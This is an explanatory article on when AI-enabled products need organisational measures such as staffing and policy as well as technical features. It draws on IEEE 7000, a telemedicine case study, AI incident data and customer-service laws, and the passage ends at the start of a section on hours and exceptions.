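# Organisational and technical measures for ethical outcomes in AI-enabled products

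## What organisational and technical measures are

An AI-enabled product is a product or service in which an AI system does part of the work the customer relies on. The company behind it can meet ethical requirements through technical and organisational measures, and many requirements need both. A technical measure is a feature that engineers build into the system, such as a filter, a button, a warning or an access control. An organisational measure is something the company does through people, money, rules or decisions, such as hiring staff or adopting a disclosure policy.

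*Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) describes an indoor tracking app for a clothes shop that locates older customers and offers them a big green help button for summoning staff. The button makes it easy to call for help, but someone has to answer each call, so Spiekermann and Winkler consider it indispensable to hire enough staff, whatever the app can do. If the shop installs the app without changing its staffing, customers will still wait for help even when the button works.

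The example comes from Value-based Engineering, a method for turning the values of the people a system affects into requirements. The engineers' association IEEE has standardised most of the method as IEEE 7000. The shop example does not depend on AI, but it applies to AI systems too, because they also create work for people. A chatbot that cannot settle a complaint has to pass it to a person, and a filter that flags suspicious messages is of little use unless somebody reads the flags.

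The app and the sales assistants form a sociotechnical system, which means the software and the people, rules and incentives around it. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020), an earlier and fuller account of the method, uses "system" only in this wide sense. In this sense, a requirement on the system can apply to the staff rota just as well as to the software.

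European data protection law uses the same pair of terms. Article 25 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) obliges a controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data) to "implement appropriate technical and organisational measures". The duty applies both when the controller chooses how to process the data and during the processing. Article 32, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 32 GDPR Security of processing*, repeats the phrase for data security and extends the duty to processors, the firms that handle data on a controller's behalf. *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, a legal study of Article 25, finds the pairing in the preamble of the earlier Data Protection Directive.

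The law does not draw a sharp line between the two kinds of measure. The EDPB's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020), issued by the board of Europe's data protection authorities, take "technical and organisational measures" to cover anything from advanced technical solutions to basic staff training. Their examples of organisational measures include internal policies, up-to-date training and rules for governing IT security. They also warn that a lack of organisational measures can "lower or even completely undermine the effectiveness of a chosen technology", which fits the shop well. But Article 25 of the GDPR concerns only personal data and prescribes no particular measure. Parts of the GDPR may also change. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported in October 2026 that the member states had agreed their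 position on a package of amendments, with negotiations still to come.

### From a value to a requirement

Value-based Engineering offers a procedure for turning any value people care about, including privacy, into something a company can build or do. The procedure goes from a core value to a value quality, then to an ethical value requirement (EVR), and finally to a system requirement.

A core value is one that the team identifies as central for this particular system in its particular setting. To find candidates, the team puts three questions to a broad group of stakeholders, each taken from a moral theory:

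- What good and bad consequences would follow if the system were in use on a large scale? (utilitarianism)
- What would it do to people's character in the long run? (virtue ethics)
- Which of the values it touches matter so much that people would want society to preserve them? (duty ethics)

Where the local culture has an ethical tradition, IEEE 7000 encourages a fourth question drawn from it. The questions produce many answers, which then need sorting. For a telemedicine start-up, Spiekermann and Winkler collected 467 positive and negative value effects, and sorting them into 14 clusters, each around one core value, took several days.

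In the shop, the core value turned out to be helpfulness. Two groups of students at the Vienna University of Economics and Business analysed the tracking system. One group read a list of ethical principles first and named privacy as the most important issue. The other group, which had not read the list, visited the shop and talked to older customers. These customers cared most about getting help on the spot and worried less about their location data once they got help in return. Spiekermann and Winkler take this as evidence that ready-made lists narrow what people notice. The evidence is thin because the groups differed in two respects, and the shop visit may have mattered more than the list.

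Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the core values together. Besides the customers' preference, they have to take account of the law, human rights agreements and the company's stated principles. Privacy may then move back above helpfulness, or at least high enough for the app to comply with the law.

A value quality is a concrete form that a core value takes, or something concrete that undermines it. IEEE 7000 calls it a "value demonstrator". The qualities of helpfulness in the shop include quick and convenient access to sales assistants, better orientation and time savings. Stakeholders seldom name every quality that matters, so the team uses law and philosophy to complete the list. For instance, people asked about the privacy of a voice assistant may object to unauthorised recording but not think of the right to transfer their data to another service.

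The next link is the EVR, which IEEE 7000 defines as an "organizational or technical requirement catering to values" that the stakeholders and the team's own analysis found relevant. The definition therefore covers both organisational and technical measures. An EVR should be specific enough to test later. In an example about consent to data processing, Spiekermann and Winkler specify that the information must be instantly accessible and understandable to laypeople, rather than only requiring that consent be "informed". They also recommend numerical thresholds where possible.

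If software has to meet the EVR, engineers derive system requirements from it. They can build a "value disposition", a characteristic of the system that makes it easier or harder for a value to appear. A button, for example, can make it easier for an app to be helpful, but engineers cannot build in helpfulness directly.

Two entries for the shop might look like this. The button and the hiring come from Spiekermann and Winkler, while the wording of the EVRs and the three-minute figure are illustrative.

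| No. | Core value | Value quality | EVR | What fulfils it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1.1 | Helpfulness | Quick access to sales assistants | A customer can call an assistant from anywhere in the shop with one touch, without searching for the control | Software: a large green help button that transmits the customer's location |
| 1.1.2 | Helpfulness | Quick access to sales assistants | An assistant reaches the customer within three minutes of the call, at any time during opening hours | Management: a decision to hire enough assistants |

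The team turns entry 1.1.1 into system requirements by asking what could prevent the shop from meeting it and writing a requirement to address each threat. A customer with poor eyesight may overlook the button on a crowded screen, so the button must be large and stand apart from everything else. The location signal may put her on the wrong floor, so the app must let her correct it. Entry 1.1.2 ends with a line in the wage budget instead of a system requirement, and updating the app will not change that.

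The team keeps the whole chain in a Value Register, where a numbering system links each requirement to the value it serves. In their 2020 article, Spiekermann and Winkler say the register should also record the priorities among the core values, the stakeholders who took part, and their agreements and disagreements over individual requirements. Executives sign for the priorities, and engineers sign for the level of protection they choose against a threat. After launch, the team can record in the register whether the expected benefits appeared and add a new EVR when the product has an unforeseen effect.

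Part of the reasoning comes from the Volkswagen emissions affair. Spiekermann and Winkler recount that it took months to establish who had decided to build the misleading software. They also expect signatures to affect behaviour, because a team has a reason to reconsider a choice that nobody is willing to sign. This is plausible, but they offer it as an argument, not a finding, and they concede that the paperwork takes time that agile software teams are reluctant to spend. The case for a register is probably strongest for organisational measures. Unlike a button, which leaves a trace in the code, a decision to put two more assistants on the Saturday shift can lapse unnoticed unless somebody has written down which value depends on it.

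### Three paths for a requirement

Once the team has written an EVR, it has to decide who will act on it. Value-based Engineering provides three paths: direct management action, standard risk-based design, and design led by an impact assessment. Spiekermann and Winkler turn to the two technical paths only where management action is not enough.

On the management path, the company's leaders act without the engineers having to build anything. The shop's hiring decision follows this path, as do all five sample EVRs that Spiekermann and Winkler derived for the telemedicine start-up. Its chief executive wanted every patient to have equal access to good specialists, regardless of money or insurance. The start-up planned a database of recommended doctors, but this would help uninsured patients only if the doctors in it agreed to treat them at an affordable price, and managers would have to secure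 that agreement.

Engineers usually handle requirements that need software through standard risk-based design. As in the help button example, they look for threats to the EVR and devise a "control" against each one. They then combine these controls with the ordinary functional requirements in a single design and test prototypes with users. Clause 9 of the published standard covers the definition of the requirements, and clause 10 covers this design process.

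Design led by an impact assessment is a stricter version for cases where failure would do serious harm. Spiekermann and Winkler reserve it for particularly critical values such as health or security, particularly risky systems, and cases where a regulator demands it. The team asks what would happen to each group of stakeholders if the company failed to meet the EVR and how likely each threat is. It then picks controls whose rigour matches the possible damage and documents the remaining risk. Engineers can sometimes calculate probabilities for security and safety but not for many social values, for which the 2020 article requires only a judgement on whether the threat is realistic. In the shop, the stored record of customers' movements might deserve this treatment, but the colour of the button would not.

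Spiekermann (2023), in *The 10 Principles of Value-based Engineering*, recommends that organisations single out high-risk values for an impact assessment, and notes that IEEE 7000 does not. A company that has followed IEEE 7000 may therefore not have carried out an impact assessment, and anyone judging its product should ask about that separately.

In practice, the organisational and technical paths overlap. A technical analysis can lead to organisational or procedural controls. For example, one threat to the help button is that a customer leaves her phone at home, and a sensible response may be to have an assistant walk the floor. Management decisions can also come before the engineering. As Spiekermann and Winkler point out, nobody can program a comprehensible consent screen until the company has decided how open and honest it wants to be with its customers. Management therefore remains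 responsible for an EVR after it goes to the engineers. IEEE 7000 creates the role of Value Lead to mediate between management and the engineers.

### Where the method comes from

Value-based Engineering grew out of value sensitive design, a research approach that Batya Friedman and others have developed since the 1990s. Value sensitive design examines the values at stake in a technology through conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Spiekermann and Winkler credit it with more than 200 case studies, but argue that it never gave companies a consistent step-by-step process.

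IEEE set out to write such a process in 2016, starting from Spiekermann's textbook *Ethical IT Innovation*. Her history of the project, published in *Technology and Society*, describes what the working group called the "two-domain problem" of how to connect innovation management with engineering so that ethical and functional requirements end up in one product roadmap. Many members also stressed that software engineers get too little time and autonomy to work on values. Spiekermann wrote the first draft in the summer of 2017, and the group answered more than a thousand comments over three ballots. IEEE (2021) approved the standard on 16 June 2021 and published it that September. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC then adopted the text by a fast-track procedure, and it appeared in November 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000.

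Spiekermann was also vice-chair of the working group, so the most detailed accounts of the method come from one of the people who developed it. This gives readers little reason to doubt the definitions, but more reason to doubt any promised results.

Use of an IEEE standard such as IEEE 7000 is "wholly voluntary", according to the front matter of the adopted text, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). This is the main practical difference from the GDPR, which obliges controllers to take organisational measures for personal data.

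*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) likewise classes the IEEE 7000 series as voluntary, and calls it "highly developer-centric" compared with the EU's AI Act and the risk management framework from NIST, the American standards institute. The label suits the standard's focus on the design stage but fits the management path poorly, because that path includes measures developers cannot take, such as hiring sales assistants.

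IEEE 7000 applies to all kinds of products and services, including AI systems, but it works at the level of requirements. According to its AI Standards Hub entry, it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to respect values such as fairness or privacy. Researchers have nonetheless used Value-based Engineering on AI-enabled products. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) applies it to a career-counselling chatbot to work out which values matter in the conversations and where the chatbot falls short of them. The paper also cites earlier work on smart toys, food-delivery apps and telemedicine platforms.

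## Deciding what a technical feature cannot do

Software can meet some requirements completely. If customers need larger text, engineers can build the setting, test it and move on to something else. Other requirements look just as technical on paper, and the company finds out only after launch that the feature works but the customers are no better off. Four questions help a team sort its requirements before it builds anything. For each ethical value requirement (EVR), the team asks whether meeting it:

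1. needs a continuing supply of people or money
2. depends on a choice between honesty and revenue
3. needs someone with authority to grant a remedy or answer for a decision
4. depends on people or firms outside the company

If any answer is yes, software alone will not meet the requirement. That is a reason to add an organisational measure, but not necessarily to drop the feature, which may still help a great deal.

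### Why software falls short

Engineers build a feature once and then maintain it, but the company has to pay its staff every month and usually needs more of them as the product attracts more customers. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) collected companies' responses to AI incidents from news reports. One report covers disturbing videos on the YouTube Kids app. YouTube began using machine learning to identify the most harmful content, but it also said that thousands of people would work around the clock to flag videos. A budget cut could remove those people without any change to the code. To answer the question about people and money, a team can imagine that the company freezes hiring and spending on launch day. If the requirement would fail within a year, the answer is yes.

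Honesty becomes a problem for management when it costs money. *A Telemedicine Case Study for the early phases of Value based Engineering* (Spiekermann, Winkler and Bednar, 2019) describes a start-up that saw its patients' diagnosis data as a possible long-term source of profit. Encryption would protect the data from thieves, but it would not stop the company from selling data that it can read itself. Only a decision to forgo the income would prevent that. Spiekermann and Winkler admit that this is hard for a small firm. Its suppliers often ask for personal data or access to customers as part of the deal, so a firm that refuses may have to pay more for their services.

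The question about authority covers remedies such as refunds, corrections and reversed decisions. Software can pay refunds automatically, but only within limits that someone with authority has set. A customer whose case falls outside those limits needs a person who can make an exception. Popchanovska and colleagues recount that Air Canada owed a customer about US$482 after an incident with its chatbot. The airline also had to pay legal costs, and it suspended the chatbot. An employee with the power to refund a few hundred dollars could probably have settled the matter for less.

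Somebody also has to answer for decisions that go wrong. In another of their cases, two lawyers had to pay US$5,000 in total because a document they submitted contained six citations that a chatbot had made up. The lawyers were responsible for the document, whichever tool they used to write it.

Outside parties matter because a company cannot control their conduct by redesigning its own product. The telemedicine start-up planned to store health data with a cloud provider and to use another firm's video software. If hackers stole the data from the cloud provider, patients would stop trusting the start-up, however well it had secured its own systems. Spiekermann and Winkler therefore recommend that the ethical analysis include at least the partners that connect directly to the product, especially those that handle personal data.

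The 2019 report contains a simple sheet for judging how much control the start-up has over each part of the service. Control over patients' stored records is "high", because the start-up had set aside resources to audit the cloud provider regularly and revise the terms of the contract. Control over the video calls is "low", because the available providers offered only standard contracts. The start-up was looking for video software that it could buy and run itself, so that the calls would become an ordinary technical task instead of depending on outsiders. The sheet also rates control over the network of doctors as "high". This may be fair for the records about the doctors, which would be stored on the start-up's own platform, but it turned out to be wrong for the doctors themselves.

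### The telemedicine case

The start-up planned to launch in Austria. Patients would fill in an online form and then talk by video to one of the company's doctors, who could write a prescription or a sick note and refer them to a specialist. For these referrals, the company would build a database of specialists by asking ordinary doctors which colleagues they would go to for their own treatment. It hoped to eventually use the form data to train an AI diagnosis tool.

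The business plan mentioned 12 values, including efficiency, convenience and privacy. Eighteen pairs of students then worked through the three moral questions of Value-based Engineering. The core values of the 14 resulting clusters were trust, equality, efficiency, privacy, honesty, accuracy, knowledge, comfort, reliability, help, fairness, patience, safety and empathy. Health was not on the list because all 14 values served it.

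The students came from a master's class in innovation management and imagined the views of patients, doctors and insurers. The 2020 article calls the students "stakeholder representatives", so readers could easily mistake them for people with a real stake in the service. The students' answers show what the method can bring up, but they are weak evidence of what patients and doctors in Austria cared about.

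The chief executive and the researchers arranged the clusters into three possible strategies:

- **Knowledge:** doctors and specialists use the platform to help each other with difficult diagnoses, and referrals grow out of this cooperation.
- **Comfort:** the service becomes the first place patients turn to, at any time, which is relatively expensive to provide.
- **Equality:** the service quickly refers anyone to a good specialist.

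The researchers recommended the knowledge strategy. The chief executive chose equality, which he had named as his main principle in their first discussion. The choice affected the software as well as the business, because a platform for doctors would have to share patient data widely and protect it well, whereas a referral service could store very little. The researchers then moved privacy above trust in the ranking because of health data law.

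Spiekermann and Winkler list four value qualities for equality. Poor and uninsured patients should be able to use the service, and it should not exclude people who have no computer or are anxious about using one. The specialists have to be willing to treat the patients who come to them, and the company's own doctors should not give some patients less care because of biased information. The five sample EVRs that the researchers derived from such qualities were all management's responsibility, and management could have started on them before anyone wrote code.

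The table applies the four questions to requirements based on the case. The exact wording, the telephone line and the subsidy are illustrative.

| Requirement | Reason for a yes | What software can do | What management has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured patients can afford the specialist they see | Money, outside parties | Show each specialist's prices | Reach agreements with specialists and perhaps subsidise treatment |
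| People who cannot use a computer can reach a doctor | People | Very little | Staff a telephone line |
| The company uses diagnosis data only for treatment | Honesty or revenue | Restrict and log access | Decide not to sell the data |
| A doctor answers for every sick note | People, authority | Draft the note and record who signed it | Employ enough doctors and let them refuse requests |
| Doctors give uninsured patients the same care | None | Hide insurance status from the doctor's screen | Approve the change |

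The last requirement depends mainly on design. Spiekermann and Winkler suggest hiding patients' insurance status from doctors so that it cannot bias them.

Some answers change over time. The 2019 report assumes that more than 10% of patients would not speak German well enough for a consultation. At the time, the company would have needed interpreters or doctors who spoke other languages. Translation software might now be good enough for some of these conversations. A team should therefore record the reason for each answer and review the answer when the technology or the business changes.

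The researchers dropped value qualities that the company could not enforce through its own measures. This keeps the list of requirements manageable, but it can hide something the whole product depends on. It would be safer to keep such items in the Value Register as assumptions and name someone to check them. For the start-up, the most important assumption was that doctors would cooperate.

The researchers presented their findings a year into the project, when the business idea was fixed. The chief executive did not want to hear that competition and distrust among doctors could undermine it. He spent another year in talks with doctors' associations. After they declined to cooperate, he abandoned the idea of ranking doctors. Spiekermann and Winkler conclude that companies should use the method as early as possible, because managers are less willing to change a product's purpose once they have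 settled on it.

An earlier briefing might have saved the company some time, but it might not have changed the chief executive's mind, because he had favoured equality from the start. The account does not explain why the associations declined. The knowledge strategy might have appealed more to doctors because it offered them something in return, but the company never tried it. The case better supports the narrower claim that no improvement to the database could have made the associations cooperate.

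### Management first or design first

Value-based Engineering looks for a management action first, whereas safety engineers tend to start with the design. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, published by the American institute for occupational safety and health, ranks five ways of protecting workers from a hazard, with the most effective first:

1. Elimination: remove the hazard.
2. Substitution: replace it with something safer.
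3. Engineering controls: keep the hazard away from people, for example with a barrier or ventilation.
4. Administrative controls: change how people work, for example through training, job rotation or rest breaks.
5. Personal protective equipment: give people gloves, helmets or respirators.

The first three rank higher because they work "without significant human interaction". Administrative controls and protective equipment need continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. A guard over a blade stays in place even when people get tired, forget their training or leave for other jobs. Engineering controls can cost more at first but tend to cost less to run. NIOSH still recommends protective equipment where other controls are not ready or do not reduce the danger enough, and considers procedures useful while an employer is putting better controls in place.

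The EU's AI Act follows a similar order for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 9(5), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development". Where appropriate, they must then add controls for the risks they cannot eliminate. They must also give information, and training where appropriate, to deployers, the organisations that use the system. The remaining risk must be acceptable. An earlier draft was stricter and would have required providers to reduce risks as far as possible.

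These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is separate from the GDPR changes still under negotiation. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amending law came into force on 27 July and postponed most of the obligations for high-risk systems. Most of these rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI systems embedded in products already covered by EU safety law. The Commission's consolidated text marks no changes to Article 9 itself.

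The two orders conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly serve different purposes. Value-based Engineering is used to work out who has to act for a value to appear. The hierarchy of controls is used to choose the protection most likely to last against a known hazard. Many values are not about hazards. Removing dangers from a shop is not enough to make it helpful, for example, because somebody still has to walk over to the customer.

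Article 9 is similarly limited. Under Article 9(3), it covers only risks that providers can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information. A shortage of shop assistants would not be such a risk, even if the shop's app were a high-risk AI system, so Article 9(5) gives a company no reason to address the shortage by building another feature.

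The most drastic measure, leaving out a feature or not collecting certain data, is often the surest way to eliminate a hazard in an AI-enabled product. Engineers can carry this out, but managers have to accept the lost income. Value-based Engineering likewise requires a company to consider not investing in a product on ethical grounds. When the start-up gave up its ranking of doctors and Air Canada suspended its chatbot, both companies removed a source of trouble through a management decision.的Putting design before procedure therefore does not mean putting technical measures before organisational ones.

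"Management first" and the safety engineers' order conflict when either a rule or a design change could meet the same requirement. The start-up's managers could have told its doctors to ignore insurance status, and a team that took "management first" literally might have stopped there. Hiding the information is better because it also works when a doctor is tired or new to the job, so in such cases the safety engineers' order is the better guide.

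But not everything engineers build deserves a high place in the hierarchy. NIOSH considers engineering controls most effective when they need minimal action from users and people cannot interfere with them. A filter that only flags messages for a reviewer and a warning that customers have to read are both closer to administrative controls, however much code they contain. It is more useful to compare measures by how much each one relies on people doing the right thing every time than by which department made it.

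A team can combine the two orders in four steps:

1. Consider whether the company should drop the feature, or stop collecting the data, that causes the problem.
2. Put the four questions to each remaining requirement and add an organisational measure wherever the answer is yes.
3. If a design change and a procedure could both do the same job, choose the design change.
4. Use procedures and training for the risk that is left, and as a stopgap while engineers work on the design.

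### Two sorting errors

One error is to build a feature to solve a staffing or policy problem. Andrew Selbst and colleagues called this the "solutionism trap" in 2019, the failure to consider that the best solution may not involve technology. Software companies can easily make this mistake because a new feature may be easier to get approved than new staff.

The clearest symptom is that people use the feature more and more while their situation stays the same. In the clothes shop, customers would press the help button more often each month and wait just as long. The start-up's database could have produced thousands of referrals without getting many poor patients treated. Other symptoms are easier to spot inside the company:

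- Every new release promises to fix the same complaint.
- An engineer is responsible for the requirement but has no budget for staff and no say over policy.
- Progress reports count what the software did, such as alerts sent, and leave out what happened to the customers.

A company can expect too much of automated checks. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* proposes three "gates" at each stage of an AI system's life. One checks performance and safety against numerical thresholds, another checks legal and procedural compliance, and the third checks carbon and water use. The gates can automatically hold back a system that fails. They suit requirements that a computer can measure, such as a limit on the difference in error rates between groups of users. A gate could check that a staffing plan exists but could not provide the staff. The proposal also includes ways to escalate problems,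 so it does not have to leave everything to software. The paper sets out a plan for evaluating the gates but reports no results.

The opposite error is to write a procedure where a design change would remove the hazard. A new rule is tempting because a manager can send it to everyone in an afternoon, while a change to the software may take weeks. The symptoms tend to appear later:

- The same mistake returns after each round of training.
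- The instructions get longer with every incident.
- Mistakes are most common at busy times and among new staff.
- Incident reports end with a reminder to be more careful.

One lawyer in Texas had to pay a US$2,000 penalty and attend a course on generative AI after submitting made-up legal citations, Popchanovska and colleagues report. The course may well help, but it relies on the lawyer remembering to check each case. A drafting tool that looked up every citation in a legal database would catch nonexistent cases even if the lawyer forgot. The lawyer would still have to answer for the document, so the organisational part of the requirement would remain. Similarly, a company that never stores a piece of data does not need a rule about which employees may look at it.

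A thought experiment can reveal either error. For a proposed feature, the team imagines that it works perfectly and asks whether the customer would then have what she needs. If she would still be waiting for help, the company has a staffing or policy problem. For a proposed procedure, the team asks how many people would follow it at the end of a long shift, and whether a change to the product would make it unnecessary.

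### How published measures divide

Most measures in published advice on AI risks are not purely technical. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 measures from 13 documents by governments, standards bodies and researchers, and sorted them into four categories.

| Category | Measures | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational processes | 295 | 36% | Testing, data governance, monitoring after launch |
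| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management, board oversight, protection for whistleblowers |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Documentation, incident reports, recourse for users |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Protecting models from theft, filtering content |
| Unclassified | 16 | 2% | Safety culture, "avoiding hype" |

The 12% probably understates the role of technology. Saeri and colleagues count access management as an operational process, although access controls are features that engineers build. Testing and monitoring also rely heavily on software. The categories therefore do not correspond exactly to technical and organisational measures, but even a recount that favoured technology would leave many measures that depend on people and decisions.

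Two of the four sorting questions have few corresponding measures among the 831. Only 19 concern users' rights and recourse, which bear on who can grant a remedy, and only eight address conflicts of interest, for example by protecting safety decisions from pressure to make a profit. Saeri and colleagues warn that the number of mentions does not show how important a measure is or how many companies use it, and they did not assess which measures work. The documents focus on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A company that sells to the public deals with complaints and refunds every day, so it should not treat recourse as a minor concern just because it makes up 2% of this list.

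Companies often respond to actual incidents in ways that the MIT list does not cover. Popchanovska and colleagues found responses in 6,893 of 9,705 news articles about AI incidents. They gave each response up to five labels, 23,994 in total, and 9,629 of these (40%) did not fit any subcategory in the list. The subcategories they added include withdrawing a feature, paying compensation, legal action and denying responsibility. Some of these are organisational measures that a company could plan in advance, for example by deciding who may switch a feature off or how much compensation staff may offer.

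These figures are only a rough guide. A language model extracted the responses and assigned the labels, and the researchers checked samples of its work. When Saeri and colleagues tried using language models to extract measures from their own documents, the models sometimes invented, merged or left out measures, so people did that work instead. Several news articles may also describe the same incident, and companies are more likely to announce some responses than others.

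Neither list gives staffing its own subcategory. The 2026 version puts safety hiring and larger moderation teams under "Training & Supportive Measures", together with counselling for victims and media literacy programmes. A company could therefore work through either list without deciding how many people its product needs.

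## Writing a staffing requirement that can be checked

When a requirement depends on staff, the team has to write it so that someone can later tell whether the company met it. "Customers can get help" is too vague. A company with two overworked agents could claim to meet it, and a customer who had waited an hour could reasonably disagree.

The shop's second entry, under which an assistant reaches the customer within three minutes at any time during opening hours, is easier to check. But it does not settle who has to act when the assistants are late, or whether the three minutes still apply on the first day of the sales. A complete organisational requirement has six parts:

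- a threshold: how quickly the company has to respond, to what share of customers, and what starts and stops the clock
- hours: when the threshold applies
- an owner: the person who has to act when the company misses the threshold
- a budget: the money for the staff, and who may cut it
- exceptions: the events that excuse a miss
- proof: the records that show whether the company met the threshold

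Several recent laws give customers a right to reach a person instead of a chatbot or a recorded menu. They are useful examples because legislators had to write out many of these parts, and in California business groups checked the wording for problems.

### Rights to reach a person

California's governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026. It starts to apply on 1 January, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationwide. When a customer asks for a person, the business must make a "good faith effort" to connect the customer within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day. This duty applies whether or not the business uses a chatbot, even though the law is titled "Customer service chatbots".

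Companies should work from the enacted text. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), an analysis for legislators, describes the June version of the bill. Its opening summary also mentions an appointment within one hour, although the bill gave one business day.

Spain's customer service law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025), is stricter. It forbids companies to rely solely on answering machines or similar tools, and sets a three-minute limit for reaching a person. The law came into force on 28 December 2025, and its binding provision gives companies twelve months to adapt, although the preamble mentions six. *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención* (Salvador, 2026) also puts the deadline at 28 December 2026.

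Since 19 June 2026, EU Directive 2023/2673 has given consumers who use a firm's online tools, such as a chatbot or robo-advice, a right to human intervention before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. This right applies only to financial services sold at a distance. New York City proposed its own rules in autumn 2026, but they could change a great deal before becoming law, as AB 1609 did.

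| | California, AB 1609 | Spain, Ley 10/2025 | EU Directive 2023/2673 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | More than $500 million in revenue | Basic services such as energy and transport; other firms with 250 workers, over €50 million in turnover or a balance sheet over €43 million | Sellers of financial services at a distance |
| Time to reach a person | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | Under three minutes for 95% of requests, "on average" | No limit |
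| Later waits | 15 minutes at a time, one hour in total | Supervisor within three minutes, or contact the same working day | No limit |
| Hours | When the company customarily runs customer service | The company's business hours | Not fixed |
| Exceptions | Unforeseen circumstances, emergencies, outages | No list for busy periods | Not fixed |
| Proof | A public prosecutor has to bring the case | The company has to prove that it complied | No service level to prove |
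| Penalties | Up to $5,000, then $10,000 per violation | General consumer law | National law |

### Choosing the threshold

The March 2026 version of AB 1609 would have given companies five minutes to connect a customer and capped total hold time at ten minutes. The Reason Foundation objected in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) that demand for customer service routinely rises and falls, and that companies use chatbots largely to cope with these swings. In April, CalChamber (2026), writing for a coalition of business groups, called the limits infeasible. Amendments that month raised them to 15 minutes and one hour, and required only a good-faith effort to meet them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded in *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) that the good-faith wording significantly reduced the burden on companies.

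The objection about demand is a good one when a limit applies to every call. A company that must never exceed five minutes has to staff for its busiest 15 minutes and pay people to sit idle for much of the day. In a second letter in June, CalChamber (2026) warned that companies might have to staff for peak demand at all times unless callbacks and appointments counted. The coalition asked for 48 hours and got one business day. Appointments help because they move work from a busy morning to a quiet afternoon without extra staff.

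They also weaken the 15-minute limit. The April version would have let the customer choose between an appointment and the next available agent, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted text leaves that choice to the company, which could comply by offering every customer a next-day appointment, without connecting anyone within 15 minutes. A company that wants the limit to be effective should let the customer choose.

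A limit of 15 minutes also does not seem to match what customers want. The Senate Judiciary Committee quotes a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Of these, only 12% would wait more than five minutes, and another 16% would wait 11 minutes or longer. People may act differently on the phone than they say in a survey, but a team could ask its own customers the same question before setting a limit.

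Spain handles peaks with a percentage, which gives companies some slack on bad days. Unfortunately, the law adds the words "on average" (*de media*), which allow two readings. Suppose that a company receives 10,000 requests for a person in a month:

- On the first reading, the company counts how many requests it answered in time over the whole month. If 400 customers ask on Monday mornings and each waits half an hour, while everyone else gets through at once, the service level (the share of contacts answered within the stated time) is 96%. The company passes, although every Monday-morning customer had a long wait.
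- On the second reading, the company averages the waits of the fastest 95%. If 8,000 customers wait one minute and 2,000 wait 12 minutes, it can leave out the slowest 500. The average for the rest is (8,000 × 1 + 1,500 × 12) ÷ 9,500, or about 2.7 minutes. The company passes again, although one customer in five waited 12 minutes.

A separate minimum service level for each opening hour would reveal the bad Mondays. But a single hour can mislead when few people ask, because one late answer out of ten lowers the service level to 90%. It is better to combine results for the same hour over several weeks and set the hourly minimum somewhat below the overall target.

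The requirement should also state how to count customers who hang up. If the company leaves them out, its service level can improve as the queue gets longer, because the customers who would have waited longest give up first.

The EU directive avoids these problems by setting no time limit, but a company could then argue that a customer who waits 50 minutes for an adviser has still obtained human intervention. A court might find that delay unreasonable, but a manager cannot work out from the directive how many advisers to schedule.

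Spain's rules for banks and insurers have a similar weakness. For these firms, the BOE text amends an older financial law, which takes precedence over the new one. The firms must answer calls as soon as their customer service's technical and human resources allow, so the fewer people a bank employs, the less it has to do to comply. An internal requirement to provide help "subject to availability" has the same flaw.

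### Starting and stopping the clock

California and Spain both measure the wait from when the customer asks for a person, so a company can shorten its recorded waits by making it hard to ask. Spain guards against this by requiring companies to offer the option to ask for a person in the main menu and at any point in the conversation. A separate Spanish rule requires companies to answer 95% of phone calls in under three minutes, on average. A call counts as answered only if the customer can explain why she is calling and ask for a person.

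California accepts any system that recognises commonly understood commands, prompts, menu choices or spoken requests. This part of the requirement is technical. If an AI assistant replies to "let me talk to someone" with another help article, the system may never start measuring the wait, however many agents are free. The team should therefore test the assistant with the many ways people ask for a person, and measure the wait from the customer's first request.

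The end of the wait is harder to define. CalChamber asked whether connecting a customer to any live representative would be enough, or whether the representative would need the right skills, such as fraud expertise or a particular language. The enacted text does not require particular skills. It defines an agent as any natural person who provides customer service or support for the company, including a contractor. A company could therefore meet the 15-minute limit by having someone greet each customer and put her in another queue.

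The limits on later waits only partly restrict this. A customer could wait 15 minutes for the first agent and then spend most of an hour on hold, in stretches of under 15 minutes, without the company exceeding any limit. Spain instead requires trained operators who answer in real time and identify themselves. A dissatisfied customer can ask for a supervisor. The training duty also covers the people who design and manage automated tools, so a company cannot meet it by training only its call centre staff.

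In its own requirement, a company should count waiting time until the customer reaches someone who is able and allowed to deal with her kind of problem. It can measure this by recording transfers as well as first answers.

### Hours and exceptions

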